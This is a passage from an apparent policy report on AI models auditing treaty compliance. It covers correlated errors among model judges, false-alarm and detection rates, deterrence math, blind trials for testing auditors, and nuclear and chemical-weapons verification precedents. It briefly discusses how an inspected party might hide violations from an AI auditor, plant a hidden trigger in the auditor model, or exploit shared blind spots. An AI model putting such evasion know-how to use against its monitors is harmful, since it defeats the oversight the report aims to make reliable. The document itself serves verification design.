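The GPT-5.4 version of Antaeus found two flaws that the Opus 4.7 version had missed, bringing their combined total to 22 of 35. Both models missed the other 13, compared with the 9 expected if their misses were unrelated. The correlation between their misses was about 0.47, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This figure is rough because there were only 35 cases, and the shared harness may account for some of the overlap.

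*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such correlations on a larger scale, though for judgements about text. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given.

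Kohli calculated how strongly each pair of models' errors were correlated, and converted the average into a number of effective votes. For *k* models with an average correlation of φ, this is:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine models count as nine independent votes if the correlation between them, φ, is 0, and as one vote if φ is 1. The measured average φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

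The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single model. In Kohli's simulation, where the models' errors were independent, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The best single model beat the panel on two similar tests and on a third that asked which of two chatbot answers was better. Giving more weight to the more accurate models barely helped, and asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

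Choosing models from different developers did not remove the correlation. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and the French Mistral Large 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.56. Kohli warns that correlations may differ in code review. Sentence pairs are also often ambiguous, but on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes.

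A panel can still be worth having. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts judged product labels for online shops. Together they were more accurate than any single combination, even though they amounted to only 2.6 effective votes.

In a treaty audit, each party might supply one model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for how often two auditors fail together. If each is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With a detection rate of 50%, a false alarm rate of 5% and Kohli's correlation of 0.39 for both kinds of error, the panel would perform as follows:

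| Rule for returning "violation" | Detection, independent errors | Detection, correlated errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model flags the case | 75% | 65% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| Both models flag it | 25% | 35% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The models would disagree on about 30% of violations and 6% of clean cases, so the parties would need to decide beforehand what a split verdict means.

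There is also a political reason to use such a panel. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish between who controls an auditor and which technical components it shares with other auditors. Two models under separate control protect each party against an auditor that its rival has tampered with. They protect much less against a violation that both models overlook, and an inspected party with access to both models could search for such a violation.

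### Running the code, fixed tools and human experts

A second opinion on a finding is unnecessary if someone can demonstrate the problem. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes BugStone-E2E, an IBM system that turns past security fixes into rules for finding similar flaws. Its models reported 2,933 findings in 14 programs, and the system then tried to trigger those that survived a second review. It obtained evidence from a running program, such as a crash, for 644 of the 2,933 (22%). The rest were not necessarily wrong, and the system records failed attacks separately from cases where the program could not be tested.

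BugStone-E2E also requires that the attack fail on the repaired program and succeed again once the repair is undone, because an attack would fail too on a program that no longer runs. Similarly, if the weights change in the toy-model test of the disguised "evaluation" job, an auditor could remove the suspected training step and confirm that the weights then stay the same. A test like this would also have exposed the false report about the database, since no command would have reached a database.

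A successful demonstration confirms that the code can do something forbidden, but only the logs can show whether the developer used it that way. A failed demonstration proves much less, because each run tests only one combination of settings and inputs. A program with 20 on-off settings has over a million combinations, and the job might train only when it has more than 1,000 chips or a particular checkpoint. The sealed facility could not reproduce all these conditions, so a failed demonstration alone is never enough for a verdict of "compliant".

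A static analyser applies fixed rules to code without running it, so it gives the same answer every time. It is most useful for listing every instance of a known pattern. In the largest program that Tal and colleagues tested, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported some flaws but missed others of the same kind. In five runs, it never found the places where an attacker could reach files outside the intended folder, all of which Snyk's scanner had listed. But an analyser that lacks the right rule will miss a flaw every time, as Snyk's scanner probably did with the database flaw.

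BugStone-E2E combines the two methods. A conventional program lists every place where the code calls a risky function, and a model then judges each place separately. For a treaty, the program could list every call that updates a model's weights. A developer could evade this by writing an update routine that the program does not recognise, so an auditing model would still have to search for unusual update routines.

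Human experts can judge questions that no test or fixed rule can settle, such as whether a dataset amounts to weapons training. But none of the audit studies described so far gave human experts and models the same cases with known answers, so the studies provide no human detection rate to compare with the models'. The kernel bugs in Gushchin's test and the benchmark defects that BenchGuard found can't be used to calculate one, because they include only problems that people had missed.

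Human errors also overlap. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. People's errors may still overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimates that ten human judges provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tests, about twice as many as the nine models.

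Experts are therefore better suited to checking individual findings, as the security firms did for Anthropic, than to repeating a whole audit. Even this is feasible only when there are few findings. At half an hour each, checking the roughly 1,750 reports from one run of Antaeus would take about 875 hours. In a treaty audit, the expert would also have to see some of the secret code.

### Confidence and the answer "unsure"

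An auditor could state its confidence in each verdict, and the relying party could act only on the confident ones. This works if the auditor is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. None of the audit studies described so far tested this, and the little evidence available is discouraging. Curl's security team accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had called "confirmed". Kohli cites *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which found that models acting as judges were poorly calibrated on questions where people disagree.

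Agreement between models or runs is a better-tested signal. All nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. On the other 681, the majority answer was right only 63.1% of the time. A panel that answered "unsure" unless all nine models agreed would have been wrong on 9% of the pairs it judged, compared with 28% for a majority vote on every pair, but it would have left more than two thirds of the pairs undecided. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. All nine were wrong together on 29 pairs, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

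For an auditor with a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the parties could require three matching runs for either verdict and treat anything else as "unsure". If errors were independent, the results would be:

| True state of the case | "Violation" | "Unsure" | "Compliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Clean | 0.01% | 14.3% | 85.7% |

This rule would reduce wrongly cleared violations from 50% to 12.5%, but it would send three quarters of all violations and one in seven clean cases for another check. Antaeus's results suggest that the benefit in practice could be much smaller. Its three runs with Opus 4.7 disagreed about only 6 of the 35 known flaws. All three missed 15, so the rule would have marked 43% of the flaws as absent rather than "unsure".

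## What error rates would a binding finding of non-compliance need?

When violations are rare, most of an auditor's accusations can be wrong even if it clears nearly every compliant party. This is a serious problem for a binding finding, which by agreement has legal or political consequences without further proof. If one audit in 100 involves a violation and the auditor detects about half of the violations, 95% of its accusations will be correct only if it wrongly flags at most about one compliant party in 4,000. None of the studies described so far has shown a false-positive rate anywhere near that low.

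### A thousand audits

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 audits involve a violation, and that the auditor detects 47% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases. The 47% comes from *SciCoQA*, where the best models found 46.7% of the real mismatches between papers and code. It is only a stand-in, because that test counted individual mismatches instead of verdicts on whole cases. The 1% base rate and the 5% false-positive rate are assumptions.

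| | Auditor flags | Auditor clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation present | 4.7 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Clean | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 54.2 | 945.8 | 1,000 |

The auditor flags about 5 violators and 50 innocent parties, so about 9% of its flags are correct. A verdict of "compliant" is not very informative either, because it only lowers the chance of a violation from 1% to about 0.6% (5.3 in 945.8).

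Reducing false alarms would do much more to solve the first problem than improving detection. An auditor that caught all 10 violations would still flag about 50 innocent parties, and only 17% of its flags would be right. If its detection rate stayed the same but it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean cases (also an assumed figure), it would accuse about one innocent party, and 83% of its flags would be right.

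The next table shows how much the share of correct flags changes with the base rate, with detection kept at 47%.

| Base rate | Flags correct, 5% false alarms | Flags correct, 1% false alarms | Flags correct, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9% | 32% | 83% |
| 10% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |

Rival governments would probably disagree about the base rate. With false alarms at 5%, a government that thinks its rival cheats half the time would be 90% sure that a flag was right, while an observer who expects cheating in 1% of cases would be 9% sure. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, similarly says that people with different views of the Soviet leaders' motives would demand different levels of verification for nuclear test bans.

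The base rate would also fall if audits discouraged cheating. A successful treaty could therefore lead to the base rate in the top row of the table, where most flags are wrong even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence separately from the base rate. For a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.47 / 0.05 = 9.4. In other words, the auditor is 9.4 times as likely to flag a violator as a compliant party. To update the odds of a violation, multiply them by this ratio:

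odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 1% means the odds of non-compliance are 1 to 99. A flag raises them to 9.4 to 99, which is a probability of 9.4 / 108.4, or about 9%. A verdict of "compliant" multiplies the original odds by 0.53 / 0.95 = 0.56, which lowers them by less than half.

The same formula gives the error rate that a binding finding would need. Raising the probability of non-compliance from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1) requires a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99 = 1,881. With detection at 47%, the false alarm rate could be at most 0.47 / 1,881, or about 0.025%, which is one clean case in 4,000. For 99% certainty, it could be at most about one in 21,000.

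Several weaker pieces of evidence can together reach the same level. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a power meter installed by both parties shows a pattern that is 20 times as likely with a violation as without one, and an expert's site inspection produces evidence with a ratio of 10. Combined with the auditor's flag, the ratio is 9.4 × 20 × 10 = 1,880, which raises the probability of a violation from 1% to 95%.

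Independence here means that an innocent cause of one alarm does not make the others more likely. Two AI auditors are often not independent in this sense. With the error rates and correlation from the previous section's two-model panel, one model's flag has a likelihood ratio of 10. Two flags would have a ratio of 100 if the models' errors were independent, but the correlation reduces it to about 17.

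The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, compares information from three kinds of source (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). These are the state's own reports, what inspectors collect on site, and a third group that includes news, scientific papers and information volunteered by other states.

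### Deterrence and false accusations

A treaty can work without detecting every violation, because the risk of detection also discourages cheating. Cankaya borrows a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a state will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Cheating does not pay for such a state if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

To deter cheating, the loss from being caught has to be a little over twice the gain from cheating if the detection rate is 47%, and more than five times the gain if the rate is 20%. The chance of being caught can also rise with the number of violations. If a secret project needs four separate illegal jobs, and the auditor has an independent 20% chance of detecting each one, the auditor has a 59% chance of detecting at least one.

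Error rates measured on undisguised code may not hold when the audited party hides violations to pass, so the detection rate for the best-hidden violation matters more than the average detection rate.

The gain from a violation may also be too large for any plausible penalty to deter. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a big enough lead in AI might give a state a lasting and decisive advantage. Daley also warns that detecting a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

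Cankaya's condition leaves out the cost of false alarms to a party that complies. Let *p* be the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate, *C* the cost of an accusation and *G* the gain from cheating. On average, a cheater gets *G* − *pC* and a compliant party gets −*fC*. Cheating is therefore unattractive only if:

(*p* − *f*) × *C* > *G*

In the paired test described earlier, GPT-5.5 flagged 84% of vulnerable repositories and 72% of fixed ones. If a treaty auditor performed this way, cheating would raise a party's chance of being accused by only 12 percentage points, so the loss from an accusation would have to be more than eight times the gain from cheating to deter it. If the auditor had the same detection rate but never accused compliant parties, a loss slightly larger than the gain would be enough.

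False accusations would also make states reluctant to join or stay. If errors are independent, a compliant developer with 50 audited runs a year would have a 92% chance of at least one false accusation that year at a false alarm rate of 5% per run, and a 5% chance at a rate of 0.1%.

A technical mismatch also does not show whether cheating or an error caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. If a cheater can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, the penalty becomes less credible. But if the other side treats every malfunction as cheating, Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse quickly. He cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of escalating over ambiguous technical evidence.

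Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how to investigate anomalies and to test the system beforehand to learn what usually causes its false alarms. An AI auditor makes attribution harder because it can raise a false alarm by misreading ordinary code, even when nothing has malfunctioned.

### The IAEA's design values

According to the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm about missing nuclear material at a small value, such as 1%. When inspectors check a sample of items, they commonly aim for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how thorough the check needs to be.

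These values are targets for planning inspections. The IAEA's advisers proposed its numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The 1% is also a rate for alarms that inspectors then investigate, not a standard for declaring that a state has broken a treaty.

To choose how many items to check, the IAEA uses the formula:

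*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number the state would have to falsify to divert a significant amount of material, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. If a treaty body applied this formula to 100 declared training jobs, and a violation would require falsifying at least 5 of them, it would need to audit 5 jobs for a 20% chance of detection, 13 for 50%, and 37 for 90%.

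The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a false item once they examine it. If the auditor recognised only 47% of the false jobs in the sample of 37, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to about 62%. It would fall to about 43% if the auditor recognised either all five false jobs or none of them, as might happen if all five were disguised the same way.

False alarms also accumulate across jobs. If each job had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a compliant party would be flagged at least once in 85% of these inspections. To keep the false-alarm rate for a whole inspection at the IAEA's 1%, the auditor could wrongly flag only about one job in 3,700.

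Inspectors who measure material can set their false alarm rate by choosing a threshold, because they know roughly how much their measurements vary by chance. If they raise an alarm at any gap over two standard deviations of that variation, an honest plant will trigger one about 4.6% of the time. At three standard deviations, the false alarm rate falls to 0.3%, but the chance of detecting a real loss of three standard deviations also falls, from 84% to 50%. An AI auditor's errors have no known distribution, so the parties would have to measure both the false alarm rate and the detection rate for every decision rule they considered.

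Repeating a measurement, like repeating an audit, averages out random error but not what the IAEA's glossary calls systematic error, which stays the same each time.

The IAEA also defines what its inspectors need to detect. For plutonium, a "significant quantity" is 8 kg, roughly enough that a state might be able to build a bomb. Cochran argues that a state with a large plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel could divert this much within about a month and that the plant's normal accounting errors would hide the loss. An AI treaty would likewise need to define the smallest undeclared training run that matters, and its parties might have to accept that some runs of that size would escape detection.

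### How many inspections were enough?

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events.

TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and had reduced this to seven by February 1963. The Soviet Union proposed three in 1960, withdrew the idea in 1961 and later said it might accept two or three. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying.

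The two sides even disagreed about what the United States had offered. Soviet officials left informal talks in 1962 believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. No interpreter had been present. In July 1963, Khrushchev refused all inspections, and the treaty signed that August did not ban underground tests.

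Daley argues that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not the results of technical calculations. But how useful an inspection is still depends on technical facts such as the auditor's false-alarm rate. If inspectors chose at random among the roughly 55 parties flagged in the earlier example, three inspections would have a 25% chance of reaching at least one violator and seven would have a 51% chance. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the auditor would flag only about six parties, five of them correctly, so two inspections would be sure to reach a violator.

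Opponents of an agreement can also exploit uncertainty. A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by detonating the bomb in a large cavity. Daley recounts that critics of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed that it would be difficult and would leave many other traces. People would probably argue about hidden training runs in similar ways, and Daley proposes joint testing before the two sides become fixed in their views.

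### Soviet tests near the 150-kiloton limit

A later treaty set a numerical limit, as a treaty on training compute might. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. In a message published by the Reagan Library (1984), President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" this limit. He used stronger wording for other treaties, writing that it had "almost certainly" violated one and was simply "violating" others.

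A conference paper, *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, describes detecting and identifying explosions of this size as easy, but estimating their yield, or explosive force, as "remarkably contentious". American analysts had to infer the yield from the strength of the seismic waves, which depends partly on the rock the waves pass through.

According to *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), analysts overestimated Soviet yields and made incorrect claims of cheating because they had not properly allowed for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites. A small error in seismic magnitude produces a large error in estimated yield. By a common rule of thumb, magnitude rises by about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, so overestimating the magnitude by 0.23 doubles the estimated yield.

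The Carter administration had introduced a correction for the geology in 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that tests previously estimated at around 300 kilotons now counted as compliant, and presented the correction as a way to avoid confronting the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment later reported that statistical studies of the tests were consistent with Soviet compliance.

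Some apparent violations would have occurred even without the geological error. Suppose yield estimates are unbiased and 95% of them fall within a factor of two of the true yield. A state that carried out ten 140-kiloton tests would appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit in about four. To wrongly flag only 1% of tests at exactly 150 kilotons, the other side would have to ignore any estimate below about 340 kilotons, and it would then detect only about a third of 300-kiloton tests. An auditor that estimated training compute from incomplete logs would face the same choice between false accusations and missed violations for runs near a limit.

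Opponents of a test ban also used the uncertainty to argue against further agreements. According to van der Vink and Paine, they misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and portrayed them as a fatal flaw in seismic verification. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so he was not neutral in the dispute. Renegotiation of the verification rules, which included the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, eventually changed attitudes to Soviet compliance.

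### Four uses of a verdict

How certain the relying party must be depends on what it will do next. If acting against an innocent party does harm *A* and ignoring a real violation does harm *V*, it should act when the probability of a violation exceeds *A* / (*A* + *V*). When a needless check does one twentieth as much harm as an ignored violation, this threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so a flag that is right 9% of the time justifies the check. The threshold rises to 95% when a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as an ignored violation.

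The table applies this to four possible uses, again with a base rate of 1% and a detection rate of 47%.

| Use | What follows a flag | False alarms it can tolerate | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Someone takes a closer look | As many as the reviewers can check | High detection, and some checks of cleared cases |
| Trigger for inspection | Inspectors gain access to a site or records | About 1 in 210, if half the inspections are to find a violation | Limits on the number of inspections and on what they reveal |
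| Evidence before a human panel | Experts weigh the flag with other evidence | No fixed limit, if the panel knows the rate | Reasons that the panel can check |
| Binding finding | A penalty | About 1 in 4,000 for 95% certainty, 1 in 21,000 for 99% | Agreed definitions and a way to establish intent |

For screening, the parties should favour detection over precision. In the previous section's example of three independent runs, reviewers who received every case flagged by any run would check about 150 of the 1,000 cases, including about nine of the ten violations. The IAEA already uses AI for a similar purpose. Krawec describes a system that collects public information and ranks it by relevance to nuclear inspections, and analysts then confirm or discard each item by hand.

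A trigger for inspection needs fewer false alarms, because an inspection can expose military and commercial secrets. Inspecting both parties at random some of the time also helps, so that a visit does not amount to an accusation. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. International bodies carried out 9 of the 13 types of inspection designed for suspected violations, but only 21% of all the mechanisms. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that states prefer an international body to a rival for investigating suspected violations.

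A panel can use fairly weak evidence if it knows the evidence's likelihood ratio. It can also correct an auditor that has found a real irregularity but misunderstood the rule, as curl's security team did with Anthropic's reports. To do this, its members need to see the relevant files, which a one-word verdict is meant to make unnecessary. They must also avoid counting the same evidence twice, as they would if they treated a suspicious log entry and the auditor's opinion of it as independent.

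### Should any verdict be binding?

An automatic, binding finding could stop a training run before it finished. The run in the earlier example took 22.5 days, so a panel that needed two months would usually decide after the developer had finished. An automatic finding would also not require a person to read the code, and the accused party could not block the process. In the test-ban talks of 1961, according to the State Department, the Soviet Union insisted on a veto over any inspection.

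Binding rules would also make it harder to change the standard of proof after an unwelcome result. If both parties had tested the auditor and agreed on its error rates beforehand, neither could easily dismiss the method as inadequate after an accusation.

However, the required false alarm rate is at least a hundred times lower than the 3.3% Dong measured with the strictest rule, and that rule caught only about 4% of defective programs. An innocent party would also struggle to defend itself, because the verdict would not reveal which file had caused the accusation, and showing the file to a judge could expose the secrets the sealed facility was meant to protect. Even a correct verdict might not justify a penalty, because the auditor could have found an engineer's mistake rather than deliberate cheating.

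These objections are much stronger against serious penalties than against small, reversible consequences. Daley suggests graduated responses, from extra inspections to a suspension of market access. A flag could, for example, automatically pause a run for 24 hours while the facility preserves its records. With one audit per run and a 5% false alarm rate, this would delay a compliant developer by an average of 1.2 hours per run. Even this rule would need safeguards, since a rival that learned to trigger false alarms could use them to slow the developer down.

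For serious penalties, the parties could make a finding binding only if a conventional program inside the sealed facility reproduced the violation. The AI auditor would search for a forbidden job, and the program would rerun it or recalculate its FLOP from records that both parties had authenticated. This would exclude violations that depend on a judgement, such as what a dataset was for, and so would lower the overall detection rate. But false accusations could become very rare, and if the loss from being caught were ten times the gain from cheating, a detection rate of just over 10% would still be enough to deter cheating.

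## How could both parties test the auditor before they rely on it?

Each party could secretly prepare cases, some clean and some containing a planted violation. They could then compare the auditor's verdicts with answers that nobody can change afterwards. A blind trial like this would replace the assumed error rates of the previous section with measured ones, but it would have to be large. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% would require the auditor to clear 2,995 unrelated clean cases without a mistake. Even a perfect score would not prove that nobody had hidden a trigger in the model.

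Baker and colleagues note that many technologies for verifying AI agreements have yet to be built or stress-tested. They recommend pilot programmes, for example with volunteer companies, so a first trial would not have to wait for a treaty.

### A blind trial, step by step

1. The parties agree on the rule, the types of violation it covers and the pass marks. They also decide how to count "unsure" and audits that crash or run out of time.
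2. They fix the model's weights, the harness, the instructions and the method for turning findings into a verdict, and record a hash of the whole package.
3. Each party secretly prepares the same number of clean cases and planted violations. A case consists of a declaration, the code and the training logs.
4. Each party publishes a hash of every case, and a separate hash of the answer combined with a long random number. Without the random number, the other side could hash both possible answers and see which one matched.
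5. The sealed facility shuffles the cases, and the auditor examines them under the conditions of a real audit. The facility locks away the verdicts.
6. The parties reveal their cases, answers and random numbers, and each recomputes the other's hashes. They settle any dispute about an answer.
7. They open the verdicts and score them by type of violation and by contributor.

The order of the steps protects both parties. They freeze the model before anyone writes a test case, so nobody can train it on the test material. They settle disputes before opening the verdicts, because afterwards each party would know which ruling would help it.

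In step 2, the parties would need to record more than the model's name. Ghanem and Al-Bander would record the configuration that is actually running, because a package can silently load a reduced set of rules and still show the same name and version. They would also require auditors to report detection and false alarms together, since an auditor can reach perfect detection by flagging everything. The parties also need to limit how often the auditor can answer "unsure", because an auditor that always gave this answer would never raise a false alarm.

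In step 6, each party has to reveal its cases to its rival, because the rival can check the answers only by reading the cases. Neither party would therefore submit its current production code. The trial would have to use public projects, older code that its owner is willing to disclose, and code written for the purpose.

### Why both parties contribute cases

The inspected party mainly fears false alarms. It may worry that the auditor will misread its unusual but lawful software, such as a home-made training library or an evaluation job that briefly updates a copy of the model, and it can include such code in its clean test cases. The relying party fears misses, and it can plant the violations it expects its rival to attempt. Under a mutual treaty, each government is both the inspected and the relying party, so each has reason to prepare both kinds of case carefully.

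If each party supplies half of the planted violations, neither has to trust the other's material. A government that planned to cheat might plant only obvious violations, hoping to get a weak auditor approved. If the auditor found all 50 of that government's violations but only 35 of the 50 its rival planted, the combined detection rate would be 85%. The rival, however, would judge the auditor by the 70% rate on its own cases. The parties should therefore require the auditor to pass on each half separately, so each half must be large enough to give a useful result.

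A party could also try to make the agreement fail by submitting cases labeled "clean" that any sensible reader would call violations. The agreed definitions and the dispute stage limit this, but a neutral panel would probably have to settle some disputes.

Even if both parties contribute equally to a trial, a party that has found an excellent way to hide a training run has no reason to reveal it, because its rival would then improve the auditor. The trial could therefore overstate how often the auditor catches the violations that matter most. Outside teams with no treaty obligations to evade could supply some of the missing tricks. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a public contest could try to defeat verification proposals.

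### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose the auditor's true false alarm rate is *p*. If the cases are independent, the chance that it clears all *n* clean cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the number of cases needed for 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *n*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the trial needs 299 cases. An auditor with a false alarm rate of 1% or more would get through 299 clean cases without a false alarm in fewer than 5% of trials. For small rates, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*. The table applies the formula to the rates from the previous section.

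| False alarm rate to rule out | Clean cases needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 210, for triggering an inspection | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 4,000, for a binding finding at 95% certainty | about 12,000 |
| 1 in 21,000, for a binding finding at 99% certainty | about 63,000 |

A good auditor can fail a test that allows no false alarms. An auditor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, would raise at least one false alarm in 299 cases about 26% of the time. If the parties used 628 cases and allowed up to two false alarms, they could rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, and this auditor would fail only about 3% of the time.

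The parties must choose the pass mark beforehand and limit the number of attempts. An auditor with a 1% false alarm rate has a 5% chance of passing the 299-case trial by luck. If its supporters could keep repeating the trial with new cases, the auditor would have a more than 50% chance of passing within 14 attempts.

Finding 3,000 different clean cases would be much harder than running the audits, because few organisations have the code and logs of even a hundred separate large training runs. If each audit took 85 minutes, the longest in Rowstron's test, 100 machines could finish all 3,000 in less than two days.

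### Why related cases count for less

If the parties make 30 test cases from one codebase by changing file names, settings or the size of the model, those cases may provide little more information than one. The auditor may raise 30 false alarms or none, depending on whether it misreads a data loader that all 30 share.

The formula for the effective votes of a panel, described earlier, comes from survey sampling and also applies here. If a trial has *n* cases in groups of *m*, and the auditor's errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is:

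effective cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If a trial uses 3,000 clean cases made from 100 codebases, with 30 versions of each, and ρ is 0.3, the cases are equivalent to 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.3), or about 309 independent cases. The trial could then rule out a false alarm rate above about 1%, whereas 3,000 independent cases could rule out one above 0.1%. If the auditor always gave the same result on every version of a codebase, the 3,000 cases would count as only 100, and the trial could rule out only a rate above about 3%. Running the auditor ten times on one case also doesn't count as ten independent cases.

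The parties would not know ρ in advance. They could estimate it from a pilot, or avoid needing it by taking only one case from each codebase and accepting a smaller trial.

### How precisely a trial measures detection

Suppose the auditor finds 95 of 100 planted violations. A two-sided 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 89% to 98%. An auditor with a true rate of 88.7% would find 95 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 98.4% would find 95 or fewer about as rarely.

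This interval applies to the mix of violations used in the trial. An inspected party would look for the type that the auditor misses most often. If the trial had 20 violations of each of five types, the auditor could have found all 80 violations of the other four types but only 15 of the 20 undeclared training jobs. The interval for those jobs alone is 51% to 91%. To measure the detection rate for each type as precisely as the overall rate, the parties would need about 100 violations of each type.

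Each planted violation should also have a clean twin that differs only in the forbidden part, as in the paired tests of vulnerable and repaired code. The parties can still count the twins towards the false alarm rate if each comes from a different codebase, because each twin is then related to its violation but not to the other twins. This rate would probably be higher than the rate on ordinary clean code, and the parties should report the two separately.

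### Tests for chemical weapons laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, already tests the laboratories that analyse its inspectors' samples. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must have an accredited quality system, have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and have succeeded in its last three.

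In each test, laboratories receive samples to which the organisers have added chemicals relevant to the treaty. The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) gives them 15 days to identify these chemicals and report the supporting data. The grades, which the OPCW (1997) adopted at the same conference, treat the two kinds of error very differently:

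| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Identifies every chemical |
| B | Misses one |
| C | Misses more than one but identifies more than half |
| D | Misses more than it identifies |
| Failure | Breaks a basic requirement, for example by reporting a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there |

To succeed, a laboratory must score three As, or two As and a B, in the last three tests. One false positive fails a laboratory however many chemicals it identifies. In the fiftieth test, whose results the OPCW (2022) published, a Polish laboratory properly identified five of the six chemicals, which would normally earn a B, but failed because it also reported two that were not there. Several laboratories reported an additional chemical that earned no points and still received an A. The OPCW therefore distinguishes between a false report and a finding that is not on the list,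 which many of the code-review benchmarks described earlier fail to do.

A laboratory must also prove what it reports. In the fifty-eighth test, a Hungarian laboratory reported all seven chemicals but received a D because its data were not sufficient for any of them (OPCW, 2026). An equivalent rule for AI auditors would give no credit for a correct "violation" verdict with the wrong explanation, like the "lucky hits" that Sun and Meng found.

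Laboratories from rival states take the same tests. In the fifty-eighth test, all the participating laboratories from China, Iran, Russia and the United States received an A. A South Korean laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results. The organisers must check that the samples were valid before they judge anyone, and participants can comment on their grades before they become final.

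A laboratory that does badly may be suspended or lose its designation, and either way it receives no more authentic samples. In March 2026, 4 of the 29 designated laboratories were suspended. After an error, a laboratory must explain the cause and its remedy before it can enter another test.

A laboratory needs a high detection rate to satisfy the pass rule. If each test contained seven chemicals and a laboratory had an independent 95% chance of identifying each one, it would satisfy the rule over three consecutive tests about 72% of the time. At 80% per chemical, it would do so about 6% of the time. An auditor with the 47% detection rate used in the previous section would pass about three times in a million.

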